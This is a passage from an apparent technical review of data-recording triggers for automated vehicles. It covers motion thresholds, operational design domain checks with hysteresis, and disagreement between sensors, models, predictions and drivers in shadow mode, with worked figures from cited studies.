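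Raising the thresholds would not solve the problem. Crashes are fairly easy to detect because they often exceed 1 g, but Dingus and colleagues concluded that the motion in a near-crash is virtually identical to that in many harmless situations. A driver who brakes late for a red light may produce the same curve as one who brakes for a child. The researchers had aimed to miss fewer than 10% of valid events with a false-alarm rate below 30%, but they accepted a high false-alarm rate to keep the misses down. The reviewers' verdicts were also uncertain, matching an expert's in only 88% of test judgments.

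### Events that set off no trigger

The shares in the last column of the table are shares of the events that at least one trigger found. The study's method could not count events that every trigger missed. To choose the thresholds, the researchers first applied very loose settings to roughly the first tenth of the data and had reviewers classify everything the triggers flagged. They then tightened the settings step by step and counted how many valid events were no longer detected. The resulting miss rate compares strict settings with loose ones, so it leaves out any event that did not cross even the loose thresholds.

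The continuous recordings made a real count possible, because reviewers could have watched a random sample. SHRP 2 came close to this when its reviewers coded 32,586 randomly chosen stretches of driving to learn what normal driving looked like. Analysts doing such work sometimes found events that nothing else had identified. Hankey and colleagues expect that many more remain in the data, mostly near-crashes. Their example is another vehicle almost hitting the side of the participant's car. If the driver doesn't react, the car's motion is normal, and perhaps only the driver can report the event, by pressing a button on the recorder.

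Thresholds did worse in a small field trial in Valencia, Spain. In *Identifying critical incidents in naturalistic driving data*, Tontsch, Valero-Mora and Pareja (2013) report that thresholds produced many false alarms and failed to identify safety-critical sequences, while people watching the video found a number of critical events. The trial was too small to give a general miss rate, but it shows that the misses can be substantial. The researchers could find the missed events only because the cameras had recorded continuously.

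### Adding a second stage

If a threshold lets too much through, a classifier can examine each trigger before a person does. Sudweeks built one for yaw rate. After removing vehicles with excessive counts and keeping only yaw triggers that fired alone for 2 to 3 seconds, 10,950 triggers remained, of which 620 (5.7%) were valid. The classifier worked on the shape of the whole yaw curve:

- It smoothed the readings, taken ten times a second, into a continuous curve.
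- It stretched or compressed each curve in time so that the first return to zero, and then the peaks and valleys, lined up with those of the other curves.
- It separated valid from invalid curves with penalized discriminant analysis, a statistical method suited to inputs that are strongly correlated, such as neighboring points on a curve.

Valid triggers were so rare that a classifier trained on all the data could have scored well by rejecting everything. Sudweeks therefore trained the classifier on data in which 58% of the triggers were valid, and tested it on data with the true proportion of 6%. It removed 42% of the invalid triggers. The report's summary gives the share of events kept as 92% of crashes and 81% of near-crashes, while its detailed results give 94% and 83%. The difference is unimportant because the data contained only 5 crashes and 51 near-crashes, and the 95% interval for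 crashes runs from 80% to 100%.

On this dataset, the classifier would discard about 4,300 invalid clips and 105 valid ones, so about 1 in 42 discarded clips would be valid. Precision would rise only from 5.7% to about 8%. At the prices assumed earlier, $2 to handle a clip and $500 for a valid one, the discarded clips would be well worth reviewing. The filter therefore makes sense only when reviewers or storage are scarcer than those prices reflect.

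Reviewers can also save time by reviewing only a sample of clips. UDRIVE's *Risk factors, crash causation* (2017), from a European naturalistic driving project, describes drawing a stratified random sample from the triggered situations and weighting the results by each clip's chance of selection. This gives sound estimates of how common each type of triggered event is, but leaves most events unseen, so it suits researchers better than developers looking for rare cases.

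### Safety-relevant does not mean novel

All these precision figures count a trigger as correct if it recorded a conflict. A developer looking for novel conditions needs to know how many of the conflicts were new to the model, which the 100-Car reviewers did not judge. Their categories suggest that few were. About 68% of the events were conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the most familiar situation in traffic. Conflicts with animals, objects or obstacles made up about 5%, or 477 events. If those and no others were novel, one clip in about 300 would have recorded a novel condition. The true rate could be higher, since some of the vehicles ahead may have been unusual, or lower, since many obstacles are ordinary.

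Recall is a more serious problem. As UDRIVE notes, these triggers rely on drivers' responses to unexpected situations, so they mostly record events that somebody noticed. Knipling compared triggered truck events with truck crashes from a separate study. The truck made no avoidance maneuver in 1.5% of the triggered events, but 44% of the crash involvements. Drivers had fallen asleep in 1 of 915 triggered events (0.1%), compared with 3.8% of crashes. The hourly rate of triggered events also correlated with the national pattern of traffic density (0.83), which suggests that these events partly measure how often trucks meet other vehicles.

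Knipling concludes that such events are invalid for most research into the causes of crashes. A developer doesn't need to go that far, because a near-miss can be useful training data without being typical of crashes. But the selection effect applies directly to automated driving. Like the sleeping driver, a model that fails to detect an object doesn't brake or swerve, so the accelerometer registers nothing unless the vehicle hits the object. If the vehicle misses it by a few centimeters, the system doesn't record the event, even though it may be the most valuable one of the month.

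A TTC trigger that doesn't require braking can help if it uses a sensor independent of the model that failed, but the hazard must be in that sensor's field of view. In one 100-Car crash, the driver swerved around the vehicle ahead and hit a telephone pole. The other vehicle left the radar's field of view just as the situation became critical. The same radars reported guardrails as threats where the road bent. When a person drives and the model runs only in shadow mode, the driver's braking can reveal hazards the model missed, but a trigger that compares the two is a disagreement trigger rather than a movement trigger.

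### When software brakes for nothing

Automated systems also make the opposite error of braking suddenly for no good reason. This affects ordinary cars too, because automatic emergency braking has been mandatory for newly registered cars in the European Union since July 2024. A braking trigger in such a car records the software's mistakes along with the driver's reactions.

Gong and Wang, working with Volvo Buses, examined 123 emergency-braking events in city buses and classed 63 of them, just over half, as false. They called an event false if the time to collision exceeded 1.4 seconds (a limit they raised at higher speeds) or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds of the system's activation. The second condition is questionable because the system should help distracted drivers who fail to brake. It was the only ground for classing 21 of the events as false. Without those, 42 of the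 123 events, about a third, would count as false.

Their difficulty is general. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, distinguish three meanings of "required" braking: braking that the driver would expect, braking in a situation that is dangerous by some measure, and braking without which a collision would have happened. The same clip can therefore show a false activation under one meaning and a correct one under another. Reviewers may also mistakenly approve braking for a "ghost object" that doesn't exist if the traffic happens to look dangerous for some other reason.

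To avoid relying on such judgments, Betschinske and Peters calculate where the car would have been on the path it actually drove if it had kept the acceleration it had when the system predicted a collision. If it would not have hit the other road user, whose recorded movement they leave unchanged, they class the braking as unneeded. The method assumes that the driver would not have steered away and that the other road user was not reacting to the car. They designed it to err toward calling necessary braking unneeded, which is the cautious choice for a safety test. A developer who used it to filter recordings would want the opposite bias, because a real near-collision labeled as unneeded braking might be thrown away.

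Their test also shows that a TTC trigger fires much more often on some types of road than on others. They ran a deliberately simple braking system on traffic filmed by drones. It braked when a predicted collision was less than 1.6 seconds away. Not counting cases where the recording ended too soon, it braked 169 times in 602 km of driving at intersections (about once every 3.6 km), 66 times in 1,101 km at roundabouts, and never in 35,961 km on highways. A commercial system would brake far less often, but a recorder with one TTC threshold for all roads would still use most of its recording budget at intersections.

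Whether unneeded braking is a false trigger depends on what the developer wants to record. It is a false trigger for someone collecting near-collisions, but the team responsible for the braking software would want to record it as a malfunction, and the shadow or reflection that caused it may be a novel condition. The recorder should therefore save the object that the software detected and braked for, and the predicted time to collision, along with the video, because a reviewer who only sees a bus stopping on an empty street cannot tell why it stopped.

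### Scoring unusual motion

A trigger can also use a model of normal motion instead of fixed thresholds on sensor readings. Alsawadi and Bilal (2021), in *Measuring Novelty in Autonomous Vehicles Motion Using Local Outlier Factor Algorithm*, cut an autonomous vehicle's motion-sensor readings into short windows, one for each video frame, and measured how strongly each quantity varied at different frequencies. They calculated the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a window is from its 15 nearest neighbors in the training data with how isolated those neighbors are from their own. They set the threshold by hand at 0.4, with lower scores meaning more unusual motion.

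The model was trained on five normal runs. Six abnormal runs scored mostly between −1 and 0.3, well below the threshold, and the score fell to −5.5 when the vehicle flipped upside down. But the model also flagged half of the one normal run kept for testing, which took place in a different environment with different programming. These were false triggers for anyone looking for faults, but many were arguably correct for finding novel conditions, because the vehicle was doing something the training data did not cover.

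Twelve runs are too few to establish an error rate, and the method, like a braking threshold, misses anything that doesn't affect the vehicle's motion. Alsawadi and Bilal point out that objects moved and stood in different places from run to run without affecting the scores, because motion sensors don't register them. They suggest using the score as a first check that needs little computation, to decide when to run more demanding analysis. This is risky for finding novelty, because the more demanding analysis would never examine an unfamiliar object that the vehicle drove past smoothly.

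## Can a vehicle tell when it is leaving the conditions it was approved for?

A vehicle can detect that it is leaving its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to work in, if somebody has listed the condition that changed and a sensor can measure it. This check can trigger a recording even when the vehicle is moving smoothly, such as when rain gets heavier on a straight road and no braking threshold would react. Each rule is a simple comparison, so the check is easy to verify, and most of its failures come from the list of conditions and the sensors.

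### Turning a written ODD into checks

Engineers first list the attributes of the ODD, usually in a hierarchy. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes scenery, environment and dynamic elements as the three top-level groups. Each attribute then needs a signal and a limit. Shakeri's *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* lists the conditions for a version of Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, which drives a car in highway traffic jams. That version worked only in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, on stretches of autobahn with at least two lanes, visible lane markings and no tunnels. It asked the driver to take over in heavy rain, heavy fog or a construction site.

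A simplified feature of this kind might have four attributes:

| Attribute | Written condition | Signal | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | up to 60 km/h | wheel-speed sensors | v ≤ 60 km/h |
| Rain | no heavy rain | rain sensor on the windshield | r ≤ 4 mm/h |
| Light | daylight | ambient-light sensor | E ≥ 1,000 lux |
| Road type | freeway | none; satellite position looked up in a map | map class = freeway |

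The trigger fires when any check fails:

T = NOT (v ≤ 60 AND r ≤ 4 AND E ≥ 1,000 AND road = freeway)

Speed needs almost no interpretation. "Daylight" needs a numerical threshold, and the figure of 1,000 lux comes from a rule on automatic headlamps that Matha reproduces in a lighting-industry newsletter. "Heavy rain" also needs a threshold, but the windshield sensor detects water on the glass, so engineers have to calibrate it before its readings can stand in for a rain rate. No sensor measures road type directly. The car infers it from its position and a map, and an error in either can make the result wrong.

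In *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, Torens, Gupta and colleagues automated part of this work. Their tool exports the limits from a model of the ODD and turns each into a trigger in RTLola, a language for monitoring data streams. An engineer still has to match each attribute to a signal by hand. For concepts that no sensor measures directly, the researchers point to a rule language that can define "light rain", for example, as a droplet size below one value and a rain rate below another.

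Even a perfect check will mostly record expected events. A commuter who leaves the freeway twice a day sets off the road-type check twice, which would use both clips the example car can save each day. The vehicle has its planned route, so it can ignore planned exits and record only unplanned ones.

### The DLR flight tests

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested an ODD monitor in the air. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, describe twelve flights in October 2022 with a six-rotor drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network searched the images from its downward-facing camera for people on the landing site, with mannequins playing the people. The ODD of the network was narrower than that of the aircraft:

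- Height above ground: 20 to 50 meters (aircraft: 0 to 100).
- Speed: up to 10 m/s (aircraft: up to 15).
- Camera angle: within 10 degrees of vertical (aircraft: within 45).
- Position: inside a set of overlapping geofences, which are virtual boundaries on the map.

One monitor compared these values with their limits, and another checked the image for brightness, saturation, entropy (a stand-in for contrast) and the amount of visible edges. A software switch treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if neither monitor found a problem. The operator on the ground saw the video with the detections and the monitors' results drawn on it. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot, so they could not abort a landing.

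The flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labeled a random 587 of them by hand. Across all 587, the person detector had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.51, so it missed about half of the mannequins. On the images inside the limits, its precision was 0.96 and its recall 0.87. These figures measure the detector's performance, not the monitor's, but they show that the limits separated conditions in which the detector worked from conditions in which it often failed.

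The separation was partly due to the flight plan. Half of the flights were deliberately outside the limits, most by a wide margin. One was at 80 meters, and two had the camera tilted by 45 degrees. The drone also saved images regardless of what the monitor reported, so the flights tested a filter on the network's output and did not provide a false-trigger rate for a recorder.

A test on runway images gave a much weaker result. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a runway detector only on images taken from within a standard landing approach, defined by ranges of position and attitude. They then tested it on 2,212 synthetic images, some from outside those ranges. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images. The ODD check correctly rejected 4.6% of all images, where the detector was wrong, and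 unnecessarily rejected another 15.9%, where it was right. It therefore rejected 23% of the images with errors and 20% of those without, which is little better than rejecting images at random.

Those 15.9% could still be valid triggers for someone looking for novel conditions, because the detector had never trained on images from outside the approach ranges, even if it handled them correctly. Together, the two tests suggest that an ODD check predicts failure only where its limits are close to the point where the model begins to fail.

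### Flicker at a limit

If rain falls steadily at 4 mm/h, exactly the limit in the example, and the sensor reading varies by up to 0.5 mm/h in either direction, the check will repeatedly report exits although the rain has not changed. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) expect the same rapid switching when, for example, the humidity limit is 90% and the actual humidity is close to that value.

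The usual cure is hysteresis, here with a stricter threshold for re-entering the domain than for leaving it. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software for certification, uses a thermostat to show how far apart the two must be. Let g be the gap between the thresholds and f the largest error of the reading in either direction. If the true value sits midway between the thresholds, the reading can reach both of them as soon as f ≥ g/2. The gap must therefore be more than twice the largest error:

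g > 2f

With f = 0.5 mm/h, the car could count as leaving the domain when the reading rises above 4 mm/h and as re-entering it when the reading falls below 2.8 mm/h. Steady rain at 3.4 mm/h would then give readings between 2.9 and 3.9 mm/h, which cross neither threshold.

Hysteresis can also use a time delay. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) considers a machine that switches from a data-driven controller to a cautious one when risk rises, and switches back only after the risk has been acceptable for T seconds. This suits a recorder well because the trigger still fires as soon as the vehicle leaves its approved conditions, and only the switch back is delayed.

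Each attribute needs its own hysteresis and its own trigger. If the recorder used only the combined result, it would not register that a car already outside its approved conditions because of rain had also left the freeway.

### Wrong or missing signals

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which uses automated trucks as its example, divides the problem into two claims: the vehicle classifies the attribute values correctly, and it recognizes from those values that it has left its operational design domain (ODD). Even a flawless rule for recognizing an exit is unreliable if the vehicle misclassifies the values.

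The DLR drone's ODD states height in meters above the ground, but its log files give altitude in millimeters above sea level. In the rules that Torens and colleagues generated from the ODD, the limits of 20 and 50 meters became 200 and 230, which corresponds to ground 180 meters above sea level. Forgetting the conversion would be obvious because the trigger would fire all the time, but an outdated offset is harder to notice. If the drone flew over ground at 195 meters, it could sink to 10 meters above the ground, below the 20-meter limit, and its altitude of 205 meters would still be within the converted limits. In the flight tests, the monitor avoided this by subtracting the ground elevation at each position, taken from a terrain map.

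Checks of road type can fail in the same way. A position error of a few meters can make a car on the freeway appear to be on the service road beside it, causing a false trigger. An old map can keep the vehicle from detecting that it has left its approved conditions, so the recorder misses the event. Brettin and colleagues discuss such unperceived exits as a safety problem, since the vehicle keeps driving where nobody has shown that it can stop safely.

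Some ODD attributes have no usable signal. A sensor may not be able to tell cobblestones from concrete, even though a written ODD can easily distinguish them. Dario and colleagues' ODD required clear daylight and no fog or rain, but their images had no weather data, so they checked only position and attitude. When they added artificial fog, the detector's error rate rose from 20% to between 24% and 29%, and with the strongest image noise it reached 82%. The ODD check could not detect the fog or the noise, because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same.

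A check should therefore have a third result, "unknown", for attributes whose sensor is missing or has failed. The recorder can save one clip when an attribute becomes unknown. If it treated "unknown" as "outside" and kept recording, a broken rain sensor would fill the storage.

### Limits that miss a bad combination

Separate limits allow every combination of permitted values, including some that nobody would approve. Suppose the example car needs one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s². At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) it needs about 51 meters to stop:

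16.7 × 1 + 16.7² / (2 × 4) ≈ 51 m

If rain and dusk, each within its permitted range, together cut the distance at which the car can detect an obstacle to 40 meters, the car should not exceed about 52 km/h. It is therefore driving too fast, even though all four checks pass. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition of the ODD, which Torens and colleagues quote, allows for this by letting the range of one parameter depend on another. *SOTIF risk mitigation based on unified ODD monitoring for autonomous vehicles* argues that speed limits in bad weather should depend on how far the sensors can detect objects, whereas most existing methods use how far people can see.

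Engineers can write such a rule only if they know about the interaction. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues tried to derive the boundary from recorded data. They took 622,110 states from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, declared a region containing about a tenth of them forbidden, and tested whether different boundaries would exclude it. The convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses the remaining points, wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from the forbidden region. A box made of separate limits on each parameter would do no better, because a box around the same points contains the hull. A boundary that closely follows the recorded points accepted only 4.2%, or 0.55% when the method was also given examples from the forbidden region.

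However, the closer boundary rejects more valid points. In a related test, it accepted only about 60% of the points inside the known domain, because large parts of that domain contained no recorded states. A trigger built on this boundary would fire often, but a developer may want to record permitted states with no data nearby. Used this way, the trigger no longer checks written limits and works more like an out-of-distribution score.

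### Attributes nobody listed

For the twelfth DLR flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the camera lens. The drone flew at 40 meters and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, well inside every limit on height, speed and angle. Brightness, saturation and entropy also looked much as they had on other flights. Only the edge measurement clearly showed the blur, with taped images scoring at most 0.01 and all others at least 0.1. Without it, neither monitor would have had a clear sign of a problem. The team had chosen the four image properties after interviewing perception experts.

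*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework* calls a domain description complete only if it includes every safety-relevant attribute. But engineers can't check a list for attributes that none of them has thought of. The trigger reads only the listed attributes, so two moments with the same readings always get the same result. A mattress in the lane on a bright, dry freeway gives the same readings as an empty lane, so the trigger records neither. Tighter limits would not help, since they would add recordings of ordinary and novel moments alike.

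Some listed attributes stand in for unlisted ones. The DLR team used its geofence to keep the background to a plain airfield, without streets, trees and houses that might confuse the network. Restricting a car to a few mapped streets gives similar protection, but a new kind of delivery robot can still appear on one of them. Adding "no unfamiliar objects" to the ODD would not solve the problem, because engineers would then need a signal for unfamiliarity, which requires a different kind of trigger.

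An ODD check can therefore detect when a vehicle leaves the listed limits, but it cannot identify novel conditions within them, of which there may be many. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a model only approximates its ODD and leaves parts of it inadequately covered. In Dario and colleagues' test, which used only runways absent from the detector's training data, 77% of the images with errors were within the permitted ranges of position and attitude.

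### Recording on both sides of the boundary

Recordings from outside the boundary show what ended normal operation and whether the vehicle responded properly. They can also show that a limit is too cautious. Dario and colleagues' detector was right on 78% of the images outside its approach ranges, only slightly below the 80% inside. If a fleet found the same for rain above 4 mm/h, the developer would have a reason to test a wider domain. But once a car has handed control to its driver, the recording shows how a person drives in heavy rain, so the developer has to keep the model running in shadow mode to learn how it would have done.

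Recordings from just inside the boundary can show whether the model gets worse before the limit, while it is still in control and supposed to work. The DLR flights can't show this for height, because none was planned between 40 and 80 meters. They show that the detector works better inside the domain, but not whether 50 meters is the right upper limit. Clips from 45 to 55 meters would help to settle that. Recording inside the boundary also captures slow exits, such as rain that builds up over several minutes, which the ring buffer is too short to cover.

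To record near the boundary, the trigger needs a second set of limits. Torens and colleagues' tool supports these as warning bounds, which are 25 and 45 meters for the drone's height. The two warning zones cover 10 of the permitted 30 meters, a third of the range. If four attributes had warning zones this wide relative to their ranges, and varied evenly and independently, at least one would be in its warning zone 80% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁴). Warning zones therefore have to be narrow, or the recorder should save only a random sample of the moments inside them.

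Some vehicles also change their behavior near a limit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and reduce the vehicle's functions before performance becomes unsafe. If a car slows to 40 km/h as rain approaches a limit of 4 mm/h, the clips recorded just inside that limit show how the model performs at 40 km/h, not at 60. The recorder should save the operating mode with each clip, or the developer may conclude that the model copes with rain when the lower speed helped.

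## What does disagreement between sensors, models or drivers reveal?

When two sources that should agree don't, at least one of them is usually wrong. A recorder can detect the disagreement even if nobody has listed the condition that caused it, so disagreement triggers have some chance of recording a mattress in the lane, which no check on the operational design domain would flag. *IDA Intelligent Data Recording for Automated Driving* (Wurst, Botsch and Utschick) includes conflicts between sensors, and between the driver and the automated system, in its recording rules. A vehicle can also compare two models, or a prediction with what then happened. All four comparisons miss mistakes that both sources share.

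### Two sensors on the same object

To cross-check a camera against a radar, the software converts both sets of detections into one coordinate system and pairs those that lie close together. A plausible trigger fires when one sensor has tracked an object within 60 meters for half a second and the other has reported nothing within 2 meters of it. Many such mismatches have mundane causes:

- Misalignment: a camera turned by 2 degrees puts an object 60 meters away about 2.1 meters to one side, but an object 10 meters away only 0.35 meters.
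- Timing offset: if the radar data arrive 100 milliseconds late, an oncoming car with a closing speed of 40 m/s appears 4 meters out of place. A car ahead that matches the vehicle's own speed appears where it should.
- Different fields of view: a lidar on the roof may have a clear line to a cyclist whom a parked van hides from a radar in the bumper.
- Ghost targets: radar signals that bounce off several surfaces can produce objects that don't exist.

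*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews faults in cameras, lidar and radar, and lists heat and vibration among the causes of misalignment. Because misalignment errors grow with distance and timing errors with relative speed, a car can estimate both from hundreds of ordinary objects and correct for them. The recorder then needs only one clip when the alignment changes. Without this correction, every distant object could set off the trigger for the rest of the day. When sensors have different fields of view, the remedy is to compare only the areas that both can observe.

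A mismatch doesn't reveal which sensor is at fault. Possenti and colleagues note that software that combines the sensors' outputs can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, so a trigger should compare the outputs before they are combined. A third sensor can sometimes identify the faulty one. One method in their review uses radar as a fault-free reference for the camera and the lidar, which works only if the radar itself is not faulty.

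Comparing two sensors can miss conditions that degrade both. Fog scatters laser pulses and blurs camera images, but radar is much less sensitive to weather, so a camera–radar comparison is likely to reveal more in fog than a camera–lidar comparison. Agreement about an object's position does not show that it has been identified correctly. If a car carries a bicycle on its back, both sensors will report something solid in the same place, even if the camera model classifies the bicycle as a cyclist.

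### Two models on the same input

Even a vehicle with only one camera can compare the outputs of two models. The software can match the two models' detections by intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. With a cutoff of 0.5, the trigger fires when one detector's box has no counterpart from the other that overlaps it by at least that much. Small, distant objects are a typical source of false triggers. If two detectors draw boxes 12 pixels wide around the same pedestrian, a sideways shift of 4 pixels reduces the overlap to the cutoff (8 pixels out of 16). With a slightly larger shift, the trigger fires even though both detectors have found the pedestrian.

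How many real misses the trigger exposes depends on whether the detectors fail on the same objects. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 10% of objects. If their errors are independent, B finds 90% of the objects that A misses, and disagreement exposes those misses. If the errors are correlated, let q be the miss rate of each detector and ρ the correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both always miss the same objects:

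P(both miss) = q² + ρ × q(1 − q)

share of A's misses exposed = 1 − P(both miss) / q = (1 − q)(1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, both detectors miss 5.5% of objects, so disagreement exposes only 45% of A's misses.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured such correlations between small neural networks that classified images of letters and digits. The last column applies its results to the two detectors in the example.

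| Pair of networks | Error correlation | A's misses exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors (theoretical) | 0 | 90% |
| Digits viewed from different angles | 0.25 | 68% |
| Same letters, separate training data | 0.58 | 38% |
| Same letters, same training data | 0.71 | 26% |

Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference, so copies of one model that differ only in their starting weights are a weak cross-check. The result for different angles probably overstates the benefit, because the digit networks were wrong 18–30% of the time and networks tend to share fewer errors on hard images. For classifiers, the table somewhat understates how many errors disagreement can reveal, since two networks that are both wrong may still give different answers. Two detectors that miss the same object don't disagree, because neither reports anything.

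Confident errors were the hardest to expose by comparing two networks. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the letters into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the four most confident groups, the error correlation was at least 0.96, even for networks with different training data, architectures and starting weights. Some of these shared errors may be mislabeled test images, but comparing the networks would expose almost none of the others.

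### Why novel conditions defeat the comparison

Novel conditions tend to raise the correlation between the detectors' errors because they make both fail for the same reason. Suppose that 5% of objects are of a kind absent from both training sets, and that each detector misses 90% of these and 5.8% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the errors are independent within each group, their correlation across all objects is 0.37, and disagreement reveals 56% of A's misses. It reveals 94% of the misses on familiar objects but only 10% of those on unfamiliar ones. A developer who measured the trigger on ordinary traffic would therefore greatly overestimate how well it detects novel objects.

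Training data from different cities or with different labels helps if one set includes what the other lacks, but two large driving datasets probably omit many of the same rare objects. A different kind of sensor may help more, especially if its model doesn't need to recognize the object. Lidar can detect a mattress 20 centimeters high in the lane without any training examples of mattresses. The recorder could then trigger when the lidar detects an occupied space where the camera model detects no object.

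A trigger based on disagreement between two outputs works only if they come from separate processing. The carmaker Rivian described its on-board model at an event in December 2025 (transcript on Coconote). The model computes both a list of objects and a map of occupied space from features that already combine all the sensors, so an error in those features could affect both outputs. Rivian has announced lidar for future R2 cars, partly for redundancy. A disagreement trigger would benefit most if some of the lidar processing stayed separate.

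Developers can also train models to make different errors. Gottschalk and colleagues penalized shared mistakes during training, and at the strongest setting the correlation fell below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. A recorder using such models would miss fewer conditions but trigger falsely far more often. The two detectors in the example already disagree on 9% of objects at a correlation of 0.5. If each clip shows 20 objects and disagreements are independent across objects, 85% of clips contain at least one disagreement. A usable trigger therefore has to ignore brief disagreements and distant objects, and it needs detectors that miss far fewer than 10% of objects.

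### A prediction against what then happened

A vehicle can also check a model against the future. Wirthmüller, Klimke and colleagues (2020), in *A Fleet Learning Architecture for Enhanced Behavior Predictions during Challenging External Conditions*, built an early version, which they call a prediction watchdog. It works in three steps:

- The software predicts where a vehicle will be a few seconds later, and stores that position together with the sensor information behind it.
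- As the recording car moves, the software keeps subtracting the car's own movement from the stored position, so that the position stays fixed relative to the road.
- When the predicted moment arrives, the software compares the stored position with the actual one. If the error along or across the lane exceeds a threshold, the car sends the input, the prediction and the actual position to the developer.

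Each recording therefore already includes the right answer, so it can be used for training without anyone labeling it. The design saves bandwidth by sending numbers instead of video, which makes sense for retraining a motion model. A reviewer looking for novel conditions would also need the video, because positions alone can't show that a car swerved around a mattress.

The researchers, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, tested the watchdog in just over an hour of highway driving. For simplicity, they predicted only the test car's own movement and flagged only sideways errors above 0.2 meters. In earlier work with a similar car, the median error was 0.11 meters for predictions three seconds ahead. If errors followed a bell curve with that median size, about 22% of predictions would exceed 0.2 meters, far too many for a limited recording budget. The recorded errors seemed more common when the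 car was braking or accelerating sideways, so the watchdog would overlap with a movement trigger, although it could also fire on gentle movements that a braking threshold ignores.

The watchdog's typical false trigger is an ordinary decision that nobody could have predicted, such as a driver taking an exit without signaling. Tracking errors also cause false triggers, because if the software confuses two cars, the "actual" position belongs to the wrong one. The watchdog misses objects that the detector never found, since it has no predictions for them. It also misses strange objects that behave as expected, such as a mattress that stays where it is, as the model predicted.

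### A shadow-mode plan against the driver

Comparing a model in shadow mode with the person driving has a good chance of exposing novel conditions, because the driver's errors are unlikely to match the model's. A driver who has never seen a mattress on a road will still steer around it, while the model may plan a path straight over it.

A 2022 trigger, described in *Data Filtering Method for Intelligent Vehicle Shared Autonomy*, compares speed and steering angle over the last ten seconds. At each moment, it uses only the next command from the model, because the rest of the plan assumes that the model will be in control. It measures the difference by dynamic time warping, which matches the shapes of two curves even if they are not synchronized. Let a₁, …, aₙ be the driver's values and b₁, …, bₘ the model's. The distance between any two of them is

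d(i, j) = (aᵢ − bⱼ)²

The algorithm pairs values from the two series in time order, from the first of each to the last, without skipping any. It may pair one value with several consecutive values in the other series. The warping distance is the smallest total distance between paired values that any such pairing gives.

Suppose the driver's speed in five successive seconds is 10, 10, 8, 6 and 6 m/s, while the model's commands are 10, 8, 6, 6 and 6. Summing the squared differences second by second gives 0 + 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8. Time warping pairs both of the driver's 10s with the model's single 10, and matches the 8s and 6s in the same way, so the distance is zero. This tolerance is useful because the driver and the software don't act at the same time, but it can hide a serious fault. The distance would also be zero if the model had braked a second later than the driver rather than a second earlier,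 although a car at 60 km/h travels 17 meters in that time.

The trigger fires when the warping distance exceeds the mean plus one standard deviation from a set of tests, with separate thresholds for speed and steering. If the distances are normally distributed, about 16% exceed this threshold. The researchers chose it because they assumed, from experience, that automated systems handle about 15% of scenes badly. But if engineers recalculated the threshold for each new system, it would select about 16% of the driving regardless of how good the system was.

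The researchers first ran the trigger offline on recorded commands, which they call simulation tests. Judging from plots, they found it better than a momentary comparison at capturing moments when the driver and the software did opposite things. They then ran it live on a car's own computer. Over five test rounds, it recorded an average of 75% less than continuous recording would have. That average counts each round equally, although the two shortest rounds had the most recording. The rounds lasted 1,426 seconds in total, less than 24 minutes, and the trigger recorded 216 of those seconds, or 15%. The threshold would select close to that share by design, so the result is not evidence that the trigger chose the right moments, and the tests did not measure recall or precision. The 15% is also more than 50 times the share of driving that the example car can save.

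Shadow mode also cannot show how a model's small mistakes would add up, because the driver keeps the car in position. A model that steers slightly toward the curb at every step might hit it within seconds if it were in control, but in shadow mode each step starts from where the driver has put the car.

### Different driver or different style?

A driver who differs from the model may simply have another style. In the 2022 tests, the driver deliberately switched styles at random while following another car, so some of the recorded differences were differences of style. Drivers can also differ from a model that is right. At the Rivian event, one slide showed three possible paths through a stop sign. In the most humanlike one, the car slowed almost to a stop and then rolled through, and the speaker said that much of the company's driving data looks like that. A trigger that treated the driver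 as correct would record the model's proper stops as errors.

Adjusting the threshold to each driver's habits would remove some of these false triggers, such as those from a driver who always brakes late. But the same person may drive differently when in a hurry. *PersonaDrive* (2026) describes simulator tests in which 15 people drove under three style instructions and repeated each route three times, partly to reflect this variation within each person. It may work better to have the model propose several acceptable plans and measure how far the driver departs from the nearest one. For example, passing a parked van slowly and waiting behind it could both be acceptable, but driving into the oncoming lane to avoid something the model hasn't detected would match neither plan.

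A trigger can also be limited to differences too large to be a matter of driving style. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes one for a simulator, where an expert model takes the place of the human driver. It fires if the car has stayed below 0.1 m/s for 200 frames while the expert's target speed has averaged more than 0.4 m/s and is still above that. This rule detects only that the car is stuck, not how briskly it pulls away. Driving style is therefore a strong objection to triggers that fire on small differences in speed or steering, but a much weaker one when one driver goes and the other stops. Stricter rules also miss more events, such as a driver slowing slightly for a hazard that the model has not detected.

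### What commercial fleets use

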